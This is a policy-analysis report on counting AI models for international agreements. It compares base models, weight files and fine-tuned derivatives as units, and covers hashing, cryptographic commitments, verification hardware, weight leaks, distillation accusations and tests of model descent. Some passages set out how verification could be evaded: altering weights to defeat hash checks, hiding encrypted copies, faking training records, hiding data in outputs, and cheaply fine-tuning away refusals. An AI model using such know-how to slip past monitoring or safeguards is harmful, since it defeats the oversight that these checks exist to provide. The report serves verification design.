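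An intelligence agency's model might never reach a customer, so states would have to base their declarations on training rather than release. START I offers a precedent because it counted silos at a fixed stage of construction, before they held a missile. A government could similarly list a base model when its developer begins the large training run, record the estimated compute, and correct the figure when the run ends. If the developer abandoned the run, the government would correct or withdraw the entry.

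Removing a finished model from the list is much harder than removing a missile silo. A developer that deletes its weights cannot show that no other copy exists, so a cautious rival would keep counting the model. A list of base models is therefore likely to become a record of every base model a state has ever trained above the threshold.

### Why a fixed threshold catches more models every year

The number of large models is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Only a few models had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, but Epoch AI projects that more than 200 will have done so by 2030.

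Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the two legal thresholds by the end of 2028. They estimated the total computing power that will be available for AI, took the share for training, and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The forecast will be wrong if developers now divide their computing power differently, for instance by putting more of it into a few very large training runs. Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds that move with the size of the largest model at the time.

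| Threshold | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in existence by the end of 2028 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in existence by the end of 2028 |
| At least about a third of the largest model's compute | About 7 each year |
| At least a tenth | About 15 each year |
| At least about a thirtieth | About 21 or 22 each year |

The ranges for the fixed thresholds are 90 percent confidence intervals. The figures for the moving thresholds are medians, which also have wide uncertainty.

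A fixed threshold covers more models over time as developers train with more compute. Training compute at the frontier has roughly doubled every six months. If that continues, a developer that works at a tenth of the leader's scale and grows at the same pace will reach the leader's present level after about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. A threshold that only one leading company meets today will therefore include its smaller competitors in less than two years, while the older models stay on the list. The total may rise only because computing has become cheaper and more plentiful.

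With a moving threshold, the number of models that qualify each year stays roughly constant, which would make the list easier to manage. But a government can apply it only if it knows how much compute went into the largest model, and a rival may be keeping that model secret. Moving thresholds also drop models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone attack a power grid, it can still do so after another developer has trained one with 10^28. A moving threshold suits states that want to know who is ahead, and a fixed one suits states that worry about a particular ability.

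Both laws provide for adjustment. The European Commission must change the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. Among other things, it must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. That would probably matter most for a declaration between states. Counts from before and after a change in the threshold also couldn't be compared directly, since a drop from 150 entries to 40 might mean only that the two governments had raised the threshold.

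### Strengths and weaknesses of the count

Of the six tests, base models pass costly addition most easily. Even DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the European threshold, took about two months to train on a large cluster, so a government cannot quickly add or replace such entries. Any fixed threshold does become easier to cross, however, as chips improve and budgets grow.

The unit does nearly as well on day-to-day stability. Backups, new products, heavier use and customers' fine-tunes don't change the total. The unit is less stable over several years, because engineers learn to get more ability from the same amount of compute. The Commission cites better algorithms as a reason to revisit its threshold. Entries from 2026 and 2030 could list the same compute figure for models with very different abilities.

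A base model has a clear identity only if states agree on how to treat continued training, merging and distillation. Agreement on each looks possible, but applying the rules to another state's models would be harder. Even the European Commission, which has legal powers over the companies it supervises, may need private technical details to tell a new model from an old one with a new name. Since August 2026 those powers have included fines, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A rival state would have no such powers unless an agreement created them.

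Outsiders can find some models that nobody has declared. To identify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked through the releases of well-known developers, then searched public rankings, including Chinese ones, for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models already known to exceed that threshold, such as the original GPT-4. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a small distilled model can match an older large one, so a good score does not prove that a large run took place. Public rankings also omit models that are never made public. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers publish. To detect a secret run, a rival would have to look for chips and electricity use, and would still need to work out whether a busy data center was training one large model, training several small ones or answering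 customers.

The number of base models is a weak measure of capability, because every model counts the same. Suppose one state has a single model trained with 10^27 operations, and another has ten models trained with 1.2 × 10^25 each. The second state leads the count 10 to 1, although its ten models together used less than an eighth as much compute. START I dealt with a similar problem by assigning each type of missile its own number of warheads. The states could likewise attach a compute figure to each base model, in the form that the Commission already requires from providers. The figure would distinguish very large models from modest ones, but it would understate the capability of distilled models and those that benefit from better methods.

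Of the tests for a unit, base models are most likely to fail the one that rules out cheap, uncounted substitutes. A government that had reached a limit could improve an old model, distill a strong one into several that fall below the threshold, or, most cheaply, use a model that someone else had trained. If a state downloads a leading open-weight model, or steals a model's weights, and runs it on 10,000 chips, its own count of base models stays at zero.

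Counting base models ignores copying, so the count shows who trained a model but not who has it now. By contrast, the state that built a launcher usually also held it.

The invented developer would declare 1 or 2 base models, assuming that its main model is above the threshold. Its 20 checkpoints are stages of the main run, and the 400 customer fine-tunes and 5,000 published derivatives do not come from large runs of their own. The count depends on the small distilled model. It is 1 if the states regard distillation as later development by the same developer, and 2 if they treat the distilled model's training as a separate large run and set the threshold low enough to include it. Moving one of the developer's three sets of stored weights to a data center in another country would not change the count.

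## The weight file as the unit

Officials would have to list weight files to record all the models a state holds, including any it had downloaded or stolen rather than trained.

A count of weight files can mean the number of distinct files, each with a different set of weights, or the number of copies of a single file. If the developer backs up its final weights at a fourth site, the number of copies goes from 3 to 4 and the number of distinct files stays the same. Saving one more checkpoint adds a distinct file but no copy of the final weights. A state would have to specify in its declaration which number it is giving.

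Both counts require a way to tell whether two files are the same. Computers can do this almost perfectly, but two different files may still hold the same model for practical purposes.

### A fingerprint that is too exact

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It mixes the file into a running value one small block at a time and outputs the final value. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash, or to make two different files with the same hash.

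Engineers therefore use the hash as a fingerprint. At 2 gigabytes per second, a computer can hash DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes in

671 ÷ 2 ≈ 336 seconds,

or under six minutes. Officials on two continents could then compare 64 characters over the phone and know whether they had the same file.

The hash is much less useful for deciding how many models a state has, because even the smallest change to a file gives a different hash. Suppose an engineer picks 30 of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights and, for each one, either flips the last bit or leaves it alone. There are 2^30 ways to do this, so the engineer could make more than a billion distinct files, and users would be very unlikely to notice any difference between them.

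Ordinary engineering has the same effect. A developer may store each weight in 16 bits after training, then make 8-bit or 4-bit versions that cost less to run. A weight of 0.1234 might become 0.12. The compressed versions usually lose a little accuracy but keep most of the original's abilities. Strictly speaking, they are derivatives, but customers may not know which version they are using.

It is even possible to change the file without changing the model's behavior at all. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by 2 and by 4, applies the same function f to each result, and adds the two with weights of 3 and 5:

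y = 3 × f(2x) + 5 × f(4x)

The file stores the numbers 2, 4, 3, 5. If an engineer swaps the two internal units, the network becomes

y = 5 × f(4x) + 3 × f(2x)

and the file now stores 4, 2, 5, 3. The output is the same for every x, but the hash is different. Ten such units can stand in 3,628,800 different orders, and a layer of a large model has thousands of units. The only trace in the model's answers might be in the rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include this among the obstacles to reproducing a model's answers exactly.

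A state under a cap on distinct files would have no use for these tricks, since they raise the count. But a state could use them to hide a model. If it had stolen a rival's weights, it could flip one bit, and an inspector who searched its computers for the rival's hash would find no match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes recognizing a particular file, which a hash does well, from recognizing that two models are nearly identical despite attempts to disguise it. For the second problem, it cites research on statistical tests of whether two language models are independent of each other.

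### Checkpoints, pieces and encrypted backups

The number of distinct files a training run produces depends largely on how often the engineers save checkpoints. A 57-day run like DeepSeek-V3's would produce about 8 checkpoints if saved weekly, 57 if saved daily and 1,368 if saved hourly, with the same final model in each case.

If states declared only the final weights, a state could delete them under inspection and keep using a checkpoint from the last day of training, which is almost as good as the finished model. Early checkpoints matter less because a model saved on the first day can do very little. Two states could agree to list only checkpoints from, say, the last tenth of a run, although they would have to pick that fraction arbitrarily.

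Large models are also rarely stored as one file. A 671-gigabyte model split into 4-gigabyte pieces has 168 of them, each with its own hash. A program can combine these hashes in a hash tree by joining them in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until a single root hash remains. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses such a tree to put the records of a training run under one signed root. With 168 pieces the tree has eight levels, so an owner could show that one piece belongs to a declared model by revealing that piece and about eight hashes.

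The root changes if someone splits the same weights into 5-gigabyte pieces. States would therefore do better to agree on a standard form, with the weights in a fixed order and at a fixed precision, and hash that instead of the files as stored. This would remove accidental differences between storage systems, but an owner could still change the hash by deliberately reordering the model's internal units.

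Splitting a weight file into pieces also makes it harder to say where a copy is. If half the pieces are in one country and half in another, neither country has a working model. Some storage systems add spare pieces so that, for example, any 10 out of 14 are enough to rebuild the data. An official could report one copy spread over 14 machines, but a rival would want to know whether any one site held 10 pieces.

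Encryption hides copies more thoroughly. An encrypted backup looks like random data without the key, so an inspector could not tell whether it contained a model, medical records or nothing. Encrypting the same weights again with a new key also gives a file with a different hash. The owner can still decrypt the backup and use it like any other copy. Deleting the key makes the backup useless, but a key can be as short as 32 bytes, so a spare key is much easier to hide than the weights.

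### Committing to a file now and proving it later

Hashes are more helpful for holding a state to its own earlier statements. Harack and colleagues describe how a state can give a rival the hash of some private data and reveal the data later. The hash is then a commitment, because the state cannot swap in other data without the rival noticing. For a declaration of AI models, this could work as follows:

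1. In January, a state gives its rival a list of hashes, one for each declared set of weights. The rival learns nothing about the weights themselves.
2. In June, the rival picks an entry and asks to check it.
3. The state brings the file to a computer that both sides trust. The computer hashes it and compares the result with the January list.
4. If the hashes match, the computer runs whatever tests the two states have agreed on and releases only the results.

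The rival does not have to check every entry. Suppose a state lists 22 files, and two of the hashes belong to meaningless data instead of models. If the rival opens 10 entries at random, the chance that both false ones are among the 12 left unopened is

(12 ÷ 22) × (11 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.29,

so it has about a 71 percent chance of catching at least one. Without such checks, as Harack and colleagues warn, the committed information could be a lie that the rival discovers only much later.

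The same method can protect other parts of a declaration. Nuclear researchers have proposed it for the locations and contents of sensitive sites, which a state could commit to at once and reveal in stages. The state has to add a long random number to any short entry, such as an address, before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could hash every likely address and look for a match.

Baker and colleagues base their verification system on confidential declarations, which would include model weights, training data, code and records of use. They consider two ways to check these without exposing them. One is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it for safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The other is a small cluster of computers that both sides guard.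 The inspecting side supplies and secures the chips, while the inspected side controls what leaves the room. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would stop a determined state, and the shared clusters do not exist yet.

A matching hash shows that a file is the one a state declared, but not that the state used it. For a model in service, an inspector could take a random sample of logged questions, run them again on the declared weights, and check that the answers match. For a training run, the inspector could start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared training up to the next, and check that the resulting weights are approximately the same. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme of this kind, in which the inspector holds hashes of the checkpoints and a jointly trusted cluster does the checking. Harack and colleagues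 point out that Shavit's version needs chips that can record snapshots of the weights, and that such chips are not available.

A dishonest state could try to fake the records, for example by joining parts of two different training runs or by writing "training" code that overwrites the weights with numbers prepared in advance. Baker and colleagues list many possible countermeasures, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but say it is unclear which would be enough.

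These checks work better with more checkpoints. If a developer saved a checkpoint every hour, an inspector with the same number of chips could repeat the training between two checkpoints in an hour, whereas with weekly checkpoints it would take a week. A cap on distinct files would therefore discourage developers from keeping the checkpoints that inspectors need. Treating checkpoints as evidence about a model makes more sense than counting them as additional holdings.

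Commitments can also show that the model customers use is the one that was tested for safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure hardware that confirms the weights under evaluation are the same ones that came out of training or went into service. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a cloud company deploy a model only if the hash of its final weights matches the approved one.

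Because a hash matches only exact copies of a file, hashes suit a list of files a state may run much better than a list of files it must not have. If only approved files may run, any altered file fails the check, and an honest developer can pass by using the file it declared. But changing one bit of a forbidden file is enough to get it past a list of forbidden hashes.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* also offers a looser test, which checks whether the approved and deployed models give each possible next word the same probability, within a tolerance. The test could allow for small differences in precision, but the inspector needs access to the approved weights to run it.

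None of these methods can show that a list is complete. A state could commit honestly to 22 files and hide a twenty-third. Stored data takes up too little space to track, so Baker and colleagues try to address this problem by accounting for the time that large numbers of AI chips are in use.

### Weights as something to own, hold or export

Governments have already regulated weights, though without counting copies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the US government about their training plans and safety tests. Developers also had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

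A week before that, the Commerce Department had announced a rule that added model weights to the list of export-controlled goods and technologies. A company would have needed a license to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most foreign recipients, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. The department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying.

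China published its own draft on October 16, 2026. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 14 technologies to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The prohibited ones include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

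The draft covers the foreign deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). This distinction is sensible because a customer who uses the interface never receives the weights, so a company could have millions of foreign users without a copy of the weights leaving the country.

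AsiaOne also reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The American rule had a similar exemption. Both governments accepted that an export license cannot control who has a model's weights once the developer has published them. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for download while China's controls were still a draft.

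Export control doesn't need a count, because a single transfer to the wrong recipient breaks the rule however many copies the recipient makes. Two states that wanted to count copies would have to choose between counting by ownership and counting by location, a choice Biden's order left open by covering both ownership and possession. Suppose the invented developer keeps one of its three sets of weights in a foreign data center. If states declare what their companies own, the developer's government reports three copies and the host reports none. If states declare what is on their territory, the developer's government reports two and the host reports one. If each government picks its own rule, the two declarations could add up to four copies or to two.

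### When copies get out

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone on the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but it could not recall the copies. Before the leak it could at least have listed everyone it had given the weights to, but afterwards nobody could say how many copies there were.

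A later case shows that a hash may do little to identify a leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model under the name "miqu". Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model, so its hash would not have matched that of the original weights.

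News reports don't always distinguish a leak of weights from unauthorized use. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who reportedly reached the restricted model by guessing its location. Unauthorized users can query a running model, which may be serious, but access alone does not give them the weights. A state would have to change its declaration of weight files only if someone had copied the files.

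Unlike stealing a missile, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. After such a theft, the developer would still have its three stored sets and may honestly go on declaring three. In 2025, Harack and colleagues knew of no civilian AI data center that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. A government may therefore be unable to confirm how many copies of its own companies' models exist.

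After a leak or an open release, a declared number of copies is only a lower bound. Download statistics do not give an upper bound, because one person may download a model once and install it on a hundred machines. They can also overcount copies, because someone may download a model five times and then delete it.

Inspectors also cannot reliably verify a reduction in the number of weight files. Satellites could confirm that crews had destroyed a missile silo. An inspector can watch a technician shred a hard drive, but copies of the weight file may exist elsewhere.

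Baker and colleagues suggest a test that could go a little further. An inspector fills almost all of a cluster's memory with random data, which the cluster cannot compress or regenerate, and then asks for it back. If no outside storage is connected, a correct reply shows that the memory had hardly any room left for the old weights. The test would not detect a copy on a drive in someone's desk. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that data has not been copied.

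States might have more success preventing copies from getting out. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and see more promise in strong security that keeps the weights inside one data center and close monitoring of that center. Harack and colleagues describe how two states could guard the data center's boundary together. Equipment at the gateway would use two keys, one held by each state, to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither could read a copied file without the other's consent. The number of encrypted copies would then be unimportant, because reading them would depend on control of the keys.

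A slow connection would also help. For a different purpose, hindering secret training across many small groups of chips, Harack and colleagues cite a possible limit of about 1 megabit per second on each group's link to the outside. At that speed, sending out 671 gigabytes would take

5,368,000 megabits ÷ 1 megabit per second ≈ 5.4 million seconds,

or about 62 days, compared with nine minutes on a fast line. The operator would then need some other way to load new models. A dishonest operator could also hide data in the last digits of ordinary outputs, so even a guarded boundary is imperfect.

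### Zero copies, one copy and many

A state gains a great deal from its first copy of a powerful model, but further copies are mostly backups, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what the state can do. A useful declaration would therefore record whether a country holds a given model, and perhaps at which sites, but not how many copies it has.

Of the six tests, copies do well on identity, because comparing hashes shows whether two files match, but they do badly on almost all the others. A new copy costs almost nothing, undeclared copies are almost impossible to detect, and a state that had reached its limit could keep a late checkpoint or an encrypted backup instead. Counting distinct files works no better, because engineers can create a new one by changing a single bit.

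The totals are also unstable if copies in chip memory count. These are easy to overlook, but someone who could read the memory would have the model. On the other hand, operators often rearrange or compress weights when they load them, so a replica may not be a bit-for-bit duplicate of any file on disk. The invented developer's government could defend any of the following figures, assuming that every replica runs the final weights unchanged:

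| What the official counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct files: 20 checkpoints, the final weights and the small distilled model | 22 |
| Copies of the final weights on disk | 3 |
| Copies of the final weights on disk or loaded on chips, at night | 63 |
| The same, at peak | 183 |
| Copies on disk of all 21 files from the main training run | 63 |
| Copies of the small distilled model | Unknown |

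The figure of 22 leaves out the customers' 400 fine-tunes and the 5,000 published derivatives, each of which would have its own hash. The number 63 appears twice by coincidence. One official could reach it by adding 3 stored copies to 60 loaded ones, and another by multiplying 21 files by 3 sites. Their counts would match until the developer starts more replicas in the morning, which would raise only the first official's count.

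## The fine-tuned derivative as the unit

A hospital might use a medical version of a model while a criminal gang uses another version trained to help with fraud. A list of base models would put both versions under one entry. A list of weight files would separate them, but it would also separate two files that differ by a single bit. A list of derivatives is meant to be finer than the first and coarser than the second, with one entry for each model that someone has made from another.

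### Five ways to make one model from another

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the ways of customizing a model from light to heavy. At the light end, a company writes better instructions, changes a setting that controls how varied the answers are, or lets the model look things up in the company's documents. These methods don't change the weights, so they don't make a derivative.

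Fine-tuning changes the weights. Full fine-tuning can adjust every one of them, and it produces a new file as large as the original. A company that fully fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 separately for ten customers would have to store ten more files of 671 gigabytes each.

To avoid this, many developers train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work alongside the original ones. A common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning can change all of them:

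4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.

LoRA leaves W alone and trains two narrow tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 weights,

which is 256 times fewer. Multiplying B by A gives a table of the same shape as W, so the adapted layer can use W + BA in place of W. The engineer chooses the width of 8. A wider adapter can learn more complicated changes but takes up more space.

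If every layer had these proportions, adapters for all 400 of the invented developer's customers would need about 1.6 times as much storage as the base model (400 ÷ 256). An adapter is useless without its base model, but the engineer can also add BA to W permanently, which gives a full-sized standalone model that behaves the same way. An official who saw only the files might record one derivative as a small accessory and an equivalent one as a large model.

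Merging needs no training at all. The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight, so that 0.30 in one and 0.50 in the other become 0.40. It tends to work best when both models come from the same base. An engineer could pair up the 400 customer fine-tunes in

400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 ways,

and could make still more models by giving one parent more influence than the other. Quantisation, the rounding of weights to save space, is also cheap, and many developers would not think of the result as a new model.

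A developer can distill a model without having its original file. The developer sends questions to the existing model, called the teacher, and trains a new model, called the student, to give similar answers. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. Outsiders often get only the text, but that can be enough to transfer useful skills. The student's architecture can differ from the teacher's.

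### Distillation by rivals

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that between them the developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers used resellers to get around this. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

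| Developer | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What the questions targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

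Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, data about the requests, and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

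The post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution partly on trust. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and supports export controls. It accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which leading developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

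It is unclear whether the resulting models would count as derivatives of Claude in a declaration. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. A developer that collected all of them and trained its model on 15 trillion tokens in total would have taken about 0.1 percent of the training text from Claude. That share is small, but the questions concentrated on Claude's most valuable skills. Some of DeepSeek's requests also had Claude grade other answers, and a model can learn from such grades without copying any of Claude's sentences. States could agree that a model becomes a derivative when more than a set share of its training text comes from another model, but usually only the developer would know that share.

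### Family trees on Hugging Face

Derivatives of open-weight models are easier to find because many of their makers publish them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Uploaders can label a model with the name of its parent and how the two are related, for example as a fine-tune. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to join the models into family trees.

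Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 146 known derivatives over five generations. Of these, 18 were made directly from Granite, 5 as fine-tunes and 13 as quantised versions. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes. An official who counted only direct fine-tunes would report 5 derivatives, while one who counted every descendant would report 146.

A count weighted by use would look different again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) breaks down Hugging Face downloads by how developers made each model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, accounted for 21 percent of downloads, continued pre-training for 16 percent and quantisation for only 4 percent. The site's data and the models' documentation did not cover everything the researchers wanted to know, so they recruited four people to examine models by hand and establish, among other things,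 whether a model came from another model.

The trees are incomplete for the same reason. If an uploader doesn't name the parent, the derivative looks like an unrelated model. Uploaders can also name the wrong parent. Only 67 percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had a model card, and cards tend to get shorter and more automated with each generation. Some derivatives carry more permissive licenses than their parents' terms allow, which suggests that many uploaders are careless even about licensing. A government that took its figures from the site would also miss every derivative that a company or an intelligence agency keeps private.

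### When a derivative becomes a new model

A state could shorten the list by leaving out derivatives with only small changes. The European Commission does something similar when it decides whether an outside company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The change must make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

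For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the model has 400 billion weights, and a hospital fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of medical text. At 6 operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × 400 billion × 100 million = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP,

roughly 40,000 times less than the threshold. The hospital would need more than 4 trillion tokens to cross it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases.

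The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the model in the example would therefore become a provider only if it neither knew nor could estimate the original's compute. Two governments with different intelligence about a foreign model could reach different counts under the same rule.

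Several companies could also change a model greatly without any of them crossing the threshold. Suppose company B modifies the example model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, company C modifies B's version with another 9 × 10^24, and company D does the same to C's version. Each has stayed below 10^25. Together they have added

3 × 9 × 10^24 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 90 percent of the original training. If the Commission compared each change with the model the company had received, the threshold would be even higher for C and D, because their starting models had already had extra training.

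The guidelines also do not settle what happens when one company makes a series of changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises such companies to keep a running total in case the changes add up to a new model.

States could require a running total along the whole chain, with a new entry whenever the added compute passes a third. C's version would then get an entry, because B and C have together added 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But C can report this total only if B has disclosed how much compute it added. Running totals also give odd results when a family branches. If 50 customers each added 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to B's version, each would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 and the list would gain 50 entries, whereas the same additions to the original model would create none.

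An earlier draft of the guidelines dealt with part of this problem. The AI Office (2025), the Commission's department for AI, proposed that a modifier would also become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. Suppose the original training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the draft would have covered a modifier who could be expected to know the first figure. The final section on modifiers omits this clause and would not cover the same modifier, because the modification used just under a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg had supported the clause because it would stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing up the work.

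California's legislature took a much broader view of derivatives in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the definition of a "covered model derivative" includes unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning at that cost with 3 × 10^25 operations or more would have created a new covered model.

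The two approaches lead to different results for the same changes. The table assumes that an outside company starts with a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the European threshold 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It also assumes that 10^25 FLOP costs a little over $10 million.

| Change by an outside company | European guidelines | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an exact copy | Same model | Derivative |
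| Fine-tunes with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Same model | Derivative |
| Fine-tunes with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Same model | New covered model |
| Fine-tunes with 5 × 10^25 FLOP | New model | New covered model |

Calling an exact copy a derivative made sense for the bill's purpose, because developers had to be able to shut down a covered model and every derivative they controlled, and a shutdown that left an identical backup running would have achieved little. The definition would be much less useful for counting models, because every backup would add to the total. Read literally, the $10 million condition would also have the odd result that a backup that cost nothing counts as a derivative but a version fine-tuned for $50,000 does not, unless that version falls under another clause, such as the one for copies combined with other software.

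### Cheap changes that matter and expensive ones that don't

Compute measures how much work went into a derivative, which is a poor guide to how much a rival should worry about it. Suppose 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each are enough to stop the 400-billion-weight model from refusing dangerous requests. The fine-tuning takes

6 × 400 billion × 500,000 = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP,

about 8 million times less than the European threshold of 10^25. At the price and efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's training run, the chips would cost about $2. By contrast, a government could spend 10^25 FLOP on teaching the same model the literature of a dozen small languages. This could count as a new model, but few foreign defense ministries would be alarmed.

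Hacker and Holweg reject the assumption that fine-tuning on a small dataset is a minor change. They cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behavior widely and unexpectedly, and on poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also warns that the compute threshold may miss changes that substantially alter a model's behavior and risks.

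Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a structured risk review. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major risk. Their test can cover changes that do not alter the weights, such as connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency. They also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would be close to a register of derivatives.

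A regulator could make a risk test work because it can question a company's review and demand another, which a rival state usually can't do. Each government would have a reason to judge its own derivatives harmless, and even honest officials could disagree about how dangerous a fine-tune is. States would have to choose between a compute threshold and a risk test. They can apply the threshold consistently, but it misses some of the most dangerous changes. The risk test may catch those changes, but states using it would reach different totals for the same models.

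### Tests of descent

Researchers have developed several tests that infer whether one model descends from another by examining the models themselves rather than relying on developers' reports. The method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) requires the weights of both models being compared and tests whether their training runs began from separate random weights.

The basic test relies on the order of a layer's internal units, which doesn't affect a model's answers. If two models have separate origins, unit 1 in one has no reason to resemble unit 1 in the other. If one model comes from the other, matching units usually stay in the same positions even after a lot of fine-tuning. The researchers therefore measure how similar the two models are, then shuffle one model's units many times and measure again after each shuffle. Independent models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching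 more closely in the original order than in all of 999 shuffles.

The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone who had stolen a model could defeat the basic test by reordering the model's units, so the researchers designed another test that matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This test still works after such disguises and after changes of architecture, and it can show that two models share only some of their parts.

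Neither test is designed to detect distillation. Both define a student model that starts from fresh random weights as independent of its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. Anthropic had to rely on account and traffic data to identify the companies it accused of distillation.

Rival states would rarely hand over their weights, so tests that need only a model's answers are more practical. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and checks whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the models the test flagged as derivatives were derivatives (precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derivatives (recall).

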